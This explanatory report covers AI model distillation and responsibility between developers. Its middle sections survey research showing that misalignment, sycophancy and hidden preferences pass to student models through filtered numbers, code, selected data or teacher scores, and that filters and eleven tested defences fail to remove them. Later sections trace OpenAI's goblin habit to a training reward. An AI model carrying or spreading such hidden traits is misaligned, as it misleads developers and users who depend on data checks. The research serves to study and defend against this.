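# Responsibility and provenance when AI models learn from other developers' models

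## How models learn from other developers' models

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. That output can be the teacher's answers, the probabilities it used to choose its words, the reasoning it wrote before answering, or its scores for the student's answers. A company may distil its own large model into a smaller one that costs less to run. It may also distil another company's model, in which case the company that built the teacher is the upstream developer and the company that trains the student is the downstream developer.

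A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, and repeats. The numbers that determine those probabilities are the model's parameters, or weights, and training adjusts them a little at a time. Their starting values are called the model's initialisation. For a new model these values are random, and two models of the same design with different initialisations end up somewhat different even when trained on identical data. Fine-tuning starts from the weights of a trained model and adjusts them on a smaller, more specific dataset. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) reduces the computing resources needed for fine-tuning by leaving the existing weights unchanged and training a small set of added ones.

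### Answers and probabilities

The term "distillation" goes back to *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), which credited Rich Caruana and his collaborators with an earlier version of the idea. The three Google researchers had large networks, and groups of networks, that were accurate but needed too much computation to offer to many users. They wanted a small network that behaved the same way. An ordinary training example has a hard label, which gives only the right answer, such as "BMW" for a picture of one. For the same picture, a trained network might also assign a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot". The difference reflects what the network has learned about how things resemble each other. A student network trained on the whole set of probabilities, called a soft label, gets that information too.

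The small probabilities are often too close to zero to affect training, so Hinton and colleagues flattened them. If $z_i$ is the raw score a network gives to class $i$, its probability is

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

where $T$, the temperature, is normally 1. A higher $T$ brings the probabilities closer together. On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one 146. The smaller one made 74 when it also had to match the large network's probabilities at a temperature of 20. The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training data. After they corrected a single number in the student that made it too reluctant to answer "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had never seen one. The teacher's probabilities for the other digits had carried enough information about which of them look a little like a 3.

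With language models the simplest form of distillation uses hard labels. The downstream developer collects prompts, sends them to the teacher, saves the replies, and fine-tunes the student to make each saved token more probable. In symbols, training minimises

$$-\sum_t \log p_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the teacher's token at position $t$, and $p_S$ is the student's probability for it.

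Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford (2023) showed in *Alpaca* how cheaply a model can learn from another developer's model. They started with 175 instructions and answers that people had written, and prompted OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to generate 52,000 in the same style for under $500. They then fine-tuned the smallest version of Meta's LLaMA on these examples, which took three hours on eight processors and cost under $100. In a blind comparison, the fine-tuned model's answers won 90 times and text-davinci-003's won 89. This is weak evidence that the two models were equally capable, because the test was small and the judges were five of the paper's authors. *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical article from the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, cites later research in which models trained on another model's answers learned its style and confidence but not its factual accuracy.

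Alpaca seems to have inherited some of its behaviour from the OpenAI model it learned from, text-davinci-003, but the source of other behaviour is unclear. Its answers were shorter than ChatGPT's, which Taori and colleagues attributed to text-davinci-003's short answers. Alpaca also named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, decades after the city had lost that status. That mistake could have come from text-davinci-003's answers or from old text in LLaMA's training data, and the wrong answer would look the same either way.

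Soft labels work for language models as well. Suppose the teacher, continuing the sentence "The capital of Tanzania is", gives "Dodoma" a probability of 0.80 and "Dar" 0.15. A hard label passes on one word. A soft label passes on both figures and those for every other token, so the student also picks up how unsure the teacher was and what it nearly wrote. At each position, training then shrinks the gap between the two sets of probabilities, usually measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

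$$\sum_v p_T(v)\,\log\frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)}$$

Here $v$ runs over the vocabulary and $p_T$ is the teacher's probability. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the downstream developer sees only text, all the weight falls on the one token the teacher sampled, and the formula becomes the one for ordinary fine-tuning. The two methods therefore have the same target, but text gives a noisier estimate of it, which a developer can improve by buying more text.

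### Reasoning traces and scores

Many recent models write out their step-by-step working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. A student can train on both the trace and the answer using the same fine-tuning method, with a longer text to imitate. The gains can be large. Thinking Machines Lab reports that two older open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) scored 55.5% and 69.7% on a competition mathematics test after training on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. But a stronger teacher is not always better. Van Duijn and colleagues describe small students that gained more from a modest model's short reasoning than from a leading model's long traces.

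The teacher can also act as a grader. In reinforcement learning, the student writes an answer and receives a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more probable. A program can compute the reward when the answer is checkable, as in arithmetic or code. For an essay or a piece of advice, the developer can give a second model a list of criteria and use its score as the reward. The student then learns from the grader's preferences among the student's own answers, and its training data need not include any text the grader wrote.

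One score for a whole answer is thin feedback, since it does not locate the mistake. Imitating the teacher's text has a different weakness: the student practises only on sentences the teacher would write, and once it makes an error of its own it is in territory that training never covered. On-policy distillation addresses both problems. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, had the student write the text and the teacher supply its probabilities at every position in that text. In the version that Thinking Machines Lab uses, each token the student writes earns the reward

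$$\log p_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

which is low wherever the student wrote something the teacher would have found unlikely. The company compares this to a chess coach who marks every move of a pupil's own game. Its example is a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student treated it as plain arithmetic and forgot that ice melts. The teacher's heaviest penalties fell on the words where the reasoning went astray, and the wrong final answer drew almost none, because by then it followed from what came before.

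This detailed feedback saves a lot of computing. Thinking Machines Lab quotes figures from the Chinese company Alibaba for Qwen3, its family of open-weight models. Ordinary reinforcement learning brought a student to 67.6% on the same mathematics test after 17,920 hours of processor time, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4% after 1,800 hours.

### What a paid account gives

How much of this a downstream developer can do depends on its access to the teacher. With the weights, it can run the teacher itself and read every token's probability. With a paid account, it mostly gets text. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes a setting that once also returned the probability of each token the model had written, plus those of a few of the likeliest alternatives. This provided a partial soft label, but on-policy distillation requires probabilities for text written by the student, which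 the setting did not provide. A user's post in the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes the error message that the GPT-5 series returns for such requests: the setting does not work with reasoning models.

Providers hold back reasoning traces too. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, states in its documentation that customers never see the raw reasoning. They see a summary, which many of its models omit unless the customer requests it. A developer can still ask a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning for a finished answer, and the result may be good enough to train on.

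| Form of distillation | What the student trains on | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Answers (hard labels) | Text the teacher wrote | A paid account |
| Token probabilities (soft labels) | The teacher's probability for every possible token | The weights; some accounts have offered a few of the top probabilities |
| Reasoning traces | The teacher's working and its answer | The weights for full traces; a paid account may give summaries or reconstructions |
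| Grader scores | The student's own text, with a score for each answer | A paid account |
| On-policy, with teacher probabilities | The student's own text, with a score for each token | The weights, or a service that runs an open-weight teacher |
| On-policy, with a substitute judge | The student's own text, with a score from a judge trained on the teacher's answers | A paid account |

The method in the last row works without the teacher's probabilities. Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, collected 200,000 answers from GPT-5-Chat, an OpenAI model whose weights are not public. They trained a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish those answers from the student's. The student earned a higher reward when the discriminator rated its answers as more like the teacher's. The discriminator kept training alongside the student so that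 the student could not keep exploiting the same flaw in it. A Qwen student with 14 billion parameters went from 50.0 to 52.1 on the main test, compared with 50.6 after ordinary fine-tuning on the same answers and 51.7 for the teacher. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, produced these scores by comparing each answer with one of its own, so some of the gain may come from a resemblance to OpenAI's style. Human judges also preferred these students to the ones with ordinary fine-tuning, but the researchers did not have them compare the students with the teacher.

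Ye and colleagues found that the student with ordinary fine-tuning shared more short runs of words with GPT-5-Chat but scored lower. Copied phrasing is therefore a poor measure of how much a student has gained from a teacher, which matters for anyone trying to trace a model's origin. Other methods also need only text. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists one in which the teacher gives its scores in words and another that draws up a separate marking scheme for each prompt.

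### Own models, permitted use and unauthorised use

These methods work the same way whoever owns the teacher, but ownership matters a great deal legally and commercially. Leading developers routinely distil their own models to sell smaller, cheaper versions, and nobody objects. A developer may also have permission to use another company's model, for instance under an open-weight licence that allows it. Or it may train on a model's output in breach of the provider's terms. The terms of most commercial services forbid using output to train a competing model.

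The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) calls the first two authorised distillation and uses "adversarial distillation" for covert extraction, which often breaks a provider's terms. The Forum, an association of the large developers whose models are the usual targets, describes those who do this as malicious actors. That label does not suit everyone who trains on a model's output without clear permission. The Alpaca team, for example, restricted its release to academic research because OpenAI's terms barred the use of its models to develop competitors. The Forum concedes that every technique it lists also has harmless uses, which makes misuse hard to detect.

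Unauthorised use is also more common than the word "adversarial" suggests. According to Sokhansanj's *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (2026), Elon Musk acknowledged in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and said that AI companies generally do this to one another. At the extreme, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of using fraudulent accounts to draw more than 16 million exchanges from Claude.

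### From one training example to a person harmed

A hypothetical case shows how the origin of a model's training data can affect people outside the industry. A downstream developer building a model to answer health questions sends 50,000 prompts to another company's model, the teacher. One prompt asks how many millilitres of a children's fever medicine to give a 12-kilogram toddler. The teacher's reply is a single confident figure, with no question about which product the parent has. The figure is right for the syrup but several times too high for the concentrated drops. The developer fine-tunes an open-weight model, the student, on the full set of replies, and a pharmacy chain licenses it for its website. Months later, a parent with the drops asks the student a similar question and follows its answer, and the child is hospitalised.

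It is unclear what the student inherited. It may have picked up the figure itself, or a broader habit of answering at once where a pharmacist would ask a question first. The open-weight model may also have had the fault before distillation, in which case the chain includes a third developer. The teacher could have passed on the habit even if the downstream developer used it only as a grader, by giving brisk, definite answers the highest scores.

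Showing which of these happened is also hard, because each party holds different evidence. The parent has a record of one conversation. The pharmacy chain knows which model it licensed, but perhaps little about how that model was made. The downstream developer has the training data, if it kept it. The upstream developer may have a log of the original request, but cannot tell from the log alone whether the reply was used for training, or for which model.

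Someone may be held responsible for the injury. The pharmacy chain made the student model available to parents. The downstream developer chose the training data and could have had a pharmacist check it. The upstream developer's model produced the faulty reply, but that developer's terms may have prohibited this use, and it may never have heard of the pharmacy, the student model or the child.

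## Experiments on hidden trait transfer

A pharmacist who checked the training data in the fever-medicine example could have caught the faulty reply, because it stated the wrong dose. But checking the data does not reveal every trait a student model can learn from it. A trait is any measurable tendency of a model, such as a preference, a bias or a habit of refusing certain requests, and a student can acquire one from data that never mentions it. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues named this effect subliminal learning in a 2025 paper, which *Nature* published in 2026.

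### The number-sequence experiment

Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model that it loved owls, using a system prompt, which is a standing instruction that a model receives before the user's first message. They asked the teacher to continue short lists of numbers and discarded replies that broke the required format. They then fine-tuned a student, a fresh copy of the same model without the system prompt, on replies that passed this filter. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* that the filter removed 23% to 38% of the replies and that each student trained on 10,000 of the rest. When Cloud and colleagues asked the student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings, it favoured owls too.

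Vo and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters. They gave their teachers the preference by fine-tuning them on 90 examples about owls. The original model mentioned owls in none of 300 answers to questions about animals, while students trained only on the teachers' numbers mentioned owls in 100 of 180. Fine-tuning on any list of numbers might change how a model talks about animals, so a fair test also needs a control student, trained the same way on numbers from a teacher without the preference. Most of the experiments below include such a control.

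As well as a teacher with a harmless liking for owls, Cloud and colleagues used a misaligned one, which tends to give harmful or untruthful answers. According to the summary in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026), students inherited the misalignment from the teacher's numbers, computer code and reasoning traces. Code and reasoning traces are much closer than lists of numbers to what developers buy from one another.

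In the original experiments, the effect was reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Qwen2.5-7B, Cloud and colleagues found it for only four animals: the cat, the penguin, the panda and the phoenix. The effect mostly failed when teacher and student came from different base models. A Qwen student trained on numbers from GPT-4o showed almost no sign of the preference. This matters for responsibility between companies because a downstream developer's student usually starts from different weights than the upstream developer's teacher.

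### Why shared starting weights help

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about students that start fine-tuning from the same weights as their teacher. For a language model, these are the weights of the trained base model. The simplest form of the argument involves only one training step.

Let $f(\theta)$ be the list of outputs that a model with weights $\theta$ gives on the training inputs. Teacher and student share the weights $\theta_0$, and training then changes the teacher's weights by a small amount $d$. The teacher's outputs become approximately

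$$f(\theta_0 + d) \approx f(\theta_0) + Jd$$

where $J$, the Jacobian, is a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. The student tries to match these outputs by minimising the squared loss $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert f(\theta) - f(\theta_0+d)\rVert^2$. At $\theta_0$ the gradient of that loss is $-J^\top J d$. A step of gradient descent goes against the gradient, so with learning rate $\eta$ the student's weights change by

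$$\Delta = \eta\, J^\top J d.$$

The inner product of the student's change with the teacher's change is then

$$d^\top \Delta = \eta\, d^\top J^\top J d = \eta\,\lVert Jd\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student cannot move against the teacher's change $d$, whatever the training inputs are. If the teacher got $d$ from a small step down the slope of its own loss, for instance on text about owls, then to the same approximation the student's step cannot raise that loss.

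A model with just two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows how this works. The student trains on the output $a+b$, while the trait is a separate output, $a-2b$. A step along the trait's gradient strengthens the trait in the teacher by changing $a$ by +0.1 and $b$ by −0.2. This raises the teacher's trait output by 0.5 and lowers its training output by 0.1. The student is trained to match only the fall of 0.1, which it does by lowering both weights by 0.05. Its trait output therefore rises by 0.05, a tenth of the teacher's rise, although its training never measured the trait.

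The theorem does not guarantee a noticeable transfer of the trait, because the inner product can be zero or too small to affect behaviour. The guarantee covers only the loss that the teacher trained on, not other tendencies the teacher picked up in training. If the teacher in the example had changed only $a$, by +0.1, its trait output would have risen by 0.1 while the student's fell by 0.05. The theorem also requires a change in the teacher's weights, so it does not apply to the best-known owl experiment, which used a system prompt and left the weights unchanged. A student whose starting weights differ from the teacher's has a different Jacobian, and the gap that training reduces includes every difference between the two base models. The inner product could then have either sign, so the theorem gives no reason to expect transfer between companies, though it doesn't rule it out.

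Real training also takes thousands of steps. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether the one-step argument holds over many steps, using a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They added three meaningless outputs to the network's ten digit outputs. The teacher learned to recognise digits, while the student, which started from the same random weights, learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. Across 100 runs, the student recognised 55% of real digits on average, compared with about 10% for guessing. Its updates were almost at right angles to the direction that would improve digit recognition, but they pointed slightly towards it on 78% of steps. When the researchers removed that slight component from each update, accuracy dropped to 10%, while the student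 matched the extra outputs as well as before. A very weak effect at each step can therefore add up over a long training run, at least in a small network.

### What carries the preference

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers the most detailed explanation of hidden trait transfer in language models. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and adding a fixed list, called a steering vector, to them can often change the model's behaviour. Blank and colleagues measured the average shift that the "you love cats" prompt produced in the teacher's activations. Students acquired almost none of the preference when the researchers kept the prompt but removed this shift from the teacher, and did acquire it when they added the shift without the prompt. Fine-tuning had given the students a shift in nearly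 the same direction, and undoing it removed more than half of the trait.

This also helps predict which traits will pass to students. Among 16 animals, students generally picked up a preference for the ones whose steering vector changed the original model's stated favourite. For four animals, including raccoons and frogs, neither the steering vector nor the training had an effect.

On this account, the shift that makes a model talk about cats also slightly changes its choice of digits, in arbitrary ways specific to that model. A student with the same weights can reproduce those changes most easily by adopting the same shift. In a model from another family, the shift affects digits differently. Steering vectors from OLMo, an open research model, made Qwen's numbers harder to predict instead of easier. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that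 transfer became stronger when random noise was added to a model's weights and the noisy version was used as both teacher and student. This fits the idea that meaningless connections in the weights carry the signal.

Researchers disagree about which feature of the numbers carries the trait. One proposal is that some numbers are tied to some animals, so that raising the probability of one raises the probability of the other. Another is that the trait is carried by divergence tokens, the rare positions where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers. Cloud and colleagues found that shuffling the numbers across all of a teacher's replies sharply reduced transfer in GPT-4.1 nano, which suggests that order and context matter. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) kept only how often the teacher used each number and drew new sequences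 at random from those frequencies. These sequences still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in small Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. The feature that carries the trait may differ from model to model.

### Is the effect an artefact of cheap fine-tuning?

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is an artifact of fine-tuning with low-rank adapters (LoRA). An adapter's rank limits how many independent directions its changes can take. In their experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, transfer was weak at very low ranks, peaked at intermediate ranks (8 for cats and 64 for eagles) and weakened again at high ranks. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of the model's weights. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer with full fine-tuning in three models.

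The system prompt made just as much difference. In one test, the student trained with a system prompt that introduced it as ChatGPT. After training, its answers contained "wolf" 97.9% of the time under that prompt, but only 0.9% of the time under Qwen's usual prompt.

Feng (2026), in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data*, repeated the work on rank with the same Qwen model. Earlier teams had used one learning rate for every rank, although low ranks need larger steps. With a suitable rate, low ranks passed on the trait well, while high ranks and full fine-tuning needed more data. On 10,000 examples, full fine-tuning did not pass on the trait at any learning rate, as Nief and colleagues had reported. With 250,000 examples, every adapter rank passed it on, and full fine-tuning came close to the adapters as the data grew towards a million. The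 additional examples had to be new, since repeating the original 10,000 up to 40 times helped less than two passes over 25,800.

A million examples is a realistic amount for distillation. The DeepSeek-R1 students described in the previous section trained on 800,000. So the effect could still occur with full fine-tuning at commercial scale, although all of Feng's examples came from a teacher that had the trait and shared the student's base model.

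### Transfer between different base models

Tang and colleagues ran the broadest test of whether teacher and student must be the same model. They used Pythia and OLMo models with known differences in initialisation, the order or content of the training text, size, or architecture. The theorem does not cover two models with the same initialisation but different training, because their weights already differ by the time one teaches the other.

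Each teacher learned to prefer an animal and wrote number sequences, which the researchers filtered. They trained thousands of students on these sequences under many settings, and trained matching control students on numbers from unmodified models. Then they measured the probability that each student gave to the teacher's animal as the next word. The table shows how many students scored above every control, and how much those students gained over their matched controls.

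| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them (percentage points) | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Pythia: same initialisation, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Pythia: different initialisation, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Pythia: both different | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| OLMo: same model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
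| OLMo: same initialisation, different training text | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
| OLMo: different initialisation, same training text | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| OLMo: both different | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

Transfer occurred in every row, far more often than chance would explain. Between Pythia and OLMo, for example, 774 students beat every control, compared with 229 or fewer in 95% of random reshufflings of the data. But the gains were usually small when the models differed. The medians also make transfer look stronger than it typically was, because they exclude students that failed to beat the controls. In Pythia, the strongest transfer between different models often came after very long training, which also damaged the student's general ability to predict text.

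The largest gains show that a rare pair of models can behave very differently from a typical pair. A model can also be an effective teacher but a poor student, and Tang and colleagues sometimes saw much more or much less transfer when they swapped the two roles. A failed transfer between two companies' models is therefore weak evidence about another pair, or even about the same pair with the roles reversed.

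### How far the findings conflict

Tang and colleagues also found transfer under full fine-tuning, which seems to contradict Nief and colleagues directly. Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. Nief and colleagues mainly studied a chat model with 7 billion parameters, while most of Tang and colleagues' experiments used a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and no chatbot training.

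Their measures also differ. Nief and colleagues counted how often an animal's name appeared in the student's written answers. Tang and colleagues measured the probability of the name directly, which detects much smaller changes. Feng found that in one fully fine-tuned Qwen student, the probability of "cat" rose steadily from the start, but the word did not appear in its answers for about a thousand training steps. Common text-generation settings exclude words that the model ranks too low, so a trait can grow for a long time before it appears in the answers.

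The two teams also asked different questions. Tang and colleagues searched many training settings to find out whether transfer can happen at all. Nief and colleagues studied how it behaves under more ordinary settings, and called it an unstable channel. Both can be right, but the general claim that the effect vanishes under full fine-tuning is wrong, because the effect still occurs in Pythia and, with enough data, in Qwen itself. The narrower finding for 10,000 examples and the finding about prompts still stand.

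The two do not directly conflict over different base models, because Nief and colleagues always used the same model as teacher and student. The tension is with the view, held by Cloud and colleagues and by Blank and colleagues, that transfer needs a shared model. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu et al., 2026) also reports much weaker transfer between models than within one. The claim that transfer needs a shared model is too strong, but in practice a preference hidden in number sequences will still usually pass weakly, if at all, to an unrelated company's model.

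However, two companies may build on the same open-weight model. The student may then start from the same weights as its teacher, in which case the stronger same-model results are the relevant ones. To judge the risk, a downstream developer would have to know which model the teacher was built on, and upstream developers do not always disclose this.

### Ordinary text and selected data

Number sequences are convenient for experiments, but companies train models on answers, advice and code. Traits appear to pass between model families more easily through ordinary text of this kind. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that a favourable attitude towards a person or institution passed from a Google Gemma model to students in other families through short, ordinary answers, even after filters had removed references to the subject. A preference for Ronald Reagan appeared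 in 96% of tests on a Qwen3 student, 74% on a Llama student, 6% on a newer Gemma student and none on the control students.

These results are stronger than those with numbers, but they may not show the same effect. Prose has tone, examples and choices of emphasis, and a student model from any family has learned what these are usually associated with. A filter that removes every mention of Britain can still leave a slightly British way of writing. Some of the transfer between families through ordinary text may therefore come from meaning that the filter missed.

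Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, explain how such traces could add up. They suggest that the probability a model gives to a response $r$, after a system prompt $s$ and a user's prompt $p$, roughly follows

$$\log \Pr(r \mid s, p) \approx \langle \psi(p,r), \phi(s)\rangle,$$

where $\psi$ turns the training example into a vector and $\phi$ does the same for the system prompt. Almost any example then leans slightly towards or away from the behaviour that a given system prompt would produce, even if its subject has nothing to do with it. One example makes no difference, but thousands that all lean the same way can.

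They tested this on preference data, in which each prompt comes with a better and a worse answer. A teacher with a system prompt for some behaviour scored the existing pairs, and the researchers kept those that it favoured most compared with the same model without the prompt. In one case, the behaviour was answering in Spanish, and the student learned to do so from pairs that contained no Spanish. The effects also reached students from other model families. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports the same for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and for misalignment, with every student showing more of the trait than one trained on a random part of the same data.

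In these experiments, the teacher selected the student's training data from existing texts and wrote none of it. A developer that uses another company's model to select or rank training data could transfer a trait to its own model in the same way, and anyone searching the data for the other company's model's writing would find none.

### Misalignment under on-policy distillation

In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own text and trains on the teacher's scores for it, so here too it trains on none of the teacher's text. Askin and colleagues tested whether misalignment can pass from teacher to student this way. They fine-tuned a model on harmful answers of one narrow kind, such as bad medical advice, and used it as the teacher. The student started as the same model without that fine-tuning and trained on harmless prompts.

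The student became misaligned anyway, and more so than a student that had imitated the teacher's answers. The transfer was about as strong as when the student matched the teacher's full set of probabilities on text the teacher had written. Misalignment was greatest when the student did the kind of task on which the teacher had gone wrong, such as giving advice or summarising. The topic mattered less, so a teacher that had learned bad medical advice could make a student give bad financial advice. Changing the prompts changed the amount of misalignment, but where it appeared still depended mainly on the teacher. Training with a well-behaved teacher restored the student's behaviour.

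All of these students shared their teacher's base model, so the experiment does not show that misalignment passes between companies in this way. Tang and colleagues did test on-policy distillation between different models, using teachers with a preference for bears. The preference passed to the student in 26 of 30 pairs, including pairs from two generations of Qwen. The students' text did not mention bears, but the teacher still gave "bear" a higher probability than usual at many positions, and the student learned from those probabilities. When the researchers excluded animal names from the calculation in one pair of Pythia models of different sizes, almost none of the preference transferred. Because this route requires the teacher's probabilities, it mainly concerns teachers whose weights are public.

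### Related traits and successive students

Training on a teacher's outputs can strengthen a different trait in the student more than the teacher's own, so an investigator who looks for the teacher's trait, as an investigator probably would, can miss the inheritance. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave each teacher one of 30 favourite colours, animals or cities and measured how the probability of all 30 changed in the student. In 75.3% of cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own. This was often a closely related answer. For example, a teacher whose favourite colour was emerald could raise the probability of green more than that of emerald. In one run where the teacher's colour was vermilion, the student's probability for "red" rose from a tiny starting value to about 50,000 times that of a control student, while its probability for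 "vermilion" grew by less than a fifth. Teacher and student always shared a base model in this study, and no one has shown whether the pattern holds between companies.

Traits can also outlast the model that first had them. Vo and colleagues built three chains of ten students each. Every student was a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-7B trained only on filtered numbers from the model before it. The original teachers mentioned owls in every answer to the test questions, the first students in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth students in 21.1%. Most of the loss came at the first step and the decline then slowed, so ten generations are too few to tell whether the trait eventually disappears. The researchers also chose two of the three chains because an unusually large share of their teachers' output passed the filter, so 21.1% is a poor guide to an average chain. Because every student started from the same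 base model, the experiment doesn't show what would happen if each model in the chain came from a different company.

Without Qwen's usual system prompt, the tenth students did not mention owls in any of 180 answers, but their activations had still shifted in the same direction as the original teachers'. When Vo and colleagues added the students' shift to the untouched model, again with no system prompt, the model mentioned owls in 19% of answers. A behavioural test under one prompt can miss a trait that appears under another, which fits what Nief and colleagues found.

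### What filtering can and cannot guarantee

A filter can guarantee that training data meets the conditions it checks. If it admits only digits and punctuation, no student model will be trained on a sentence about owls. If a pharmacist removes every wrong dose from a set of medical answers, the student cannot copy those doses from it. Filtering therefore protects against the most obvious way to inherit a fault.

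Filtering the text cannot guarantee that the student is free of the teacher's traits. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that removing content related to a trait may not be enough to control what a student inherits. The theorem supports this conclusion because it holds for any set of inputs, so choosing safer prompts can shrink the student's step towards the teacher but cannot reverse it. The theorem no longer strictly applies when some of the teacher's answers are discarded, because the student then no longer matches the teacher's true outputs. The experiments show that the trait often still gets through in that case.

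Filters sometimes stop a trait only because they leave too little training data. Vo and colleagues trained eight teachers in the same way except for the random seed, and all eight mentioned owls in every answer. The share of their number replies that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. One teacher answered mostly in words, so its students had little to train on, and the trait disappeared. A developer could easily mistake this for the filter detecting the trait. But a small dataset does not always prevent transfer. In Tang and colleagues' on-policy experiments, a few hundred texts, each used many times, produced about 90% as much transfer as 20,000 texts did.

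Stronger cleaning has not solved the problem either. Draganov and colleagues tried 11 defences on the training data, including a filter designed to detect the specific preference and a second model that reworded every answer. None reliably removed the preference, though tests on the finished models sometimes revealed it. In on-policy distillation, there is no teacher's text to clean because the student does not train on any.

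Some alternatives look at the dataset as a whole or change the training. The method in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* searches for the system prompt that best accounts for a dataset, and that prompt can name the hidden trait. On randomly chosen data, it nearly always returned a bland prompt, so false alarms were rare. Liminal training penalises the student for moving away from its original behaviour early in training. It had worked in small language models, but in Kitkana and Arora's digit experiment it reduced accuracy on the hidden task only from 55% to 49%.

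After filtering, a downstream developer can show that its data contained no statement of a trait. To show that the student did not inherit the trait, the developer would have to compare the student with a control under several prompts, and look for related traits as well as the teacher's own. Even a careful comparison would cover only the traits that someone thought to test. Askin and colleagues conclude that safe distillation depends on the teacher's behaviour as well as on the data. The upstream developer usually knows far more about the teacher's behaviour than the company training the student does.

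## Flaws passed on through grading and reused outputs

Some traits, such as overusing a word, are visible in a model's answers, and also in its training scores if a reward encouraged them. These traits should be easier to trace than a hidden liking for owls. Even so, in the best-documented case, a developer took months to find the cause of a habit in its own models.

### How OpenAI traced a habit to a reward

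OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly familiar in conversation, and staff checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins asked them to include "goblin" in the check. Use of the word in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the company did not find this especially alarming.

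The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that it was concentrated in Nerdy, one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as common per response under Nerdy as elsewhere. Nerdy's system prompt asked for playful language, which explained part of this, but the increase from one model to the next suggested that training was amplifying the habit.

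The company then used Codex, its coding agent, to examine answers the model wrote during reinforcement learning. Codex compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it gave higher scores to the answers with either word in 76.2% of the datasets audited.

Training applied this reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but as creature mentions rose under that prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour. This is the most likely explanation, but some other part of training could have raised both rates. OpenAI did not report a training run without the Nerdy reward, which would have settled the question.

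The evidence about reused outputs is weaker. Developers often fine-tune a model on answers that it or an earlier model wrote. OpenAI suggests that this created a feedback loop in which the reward made creatures more common in the model's answers, some of those answers became fine-tuning examples, and the examples strengthened the habit. The company found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, along with too many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 also mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4, although it never had the Nerdy personality. But OpenAI did not say how many of the examples came from earlier models or measure how much they contributed. GPT-5.5 began training before the company had found the faulty reward, so the reward itself may also have affected the model.

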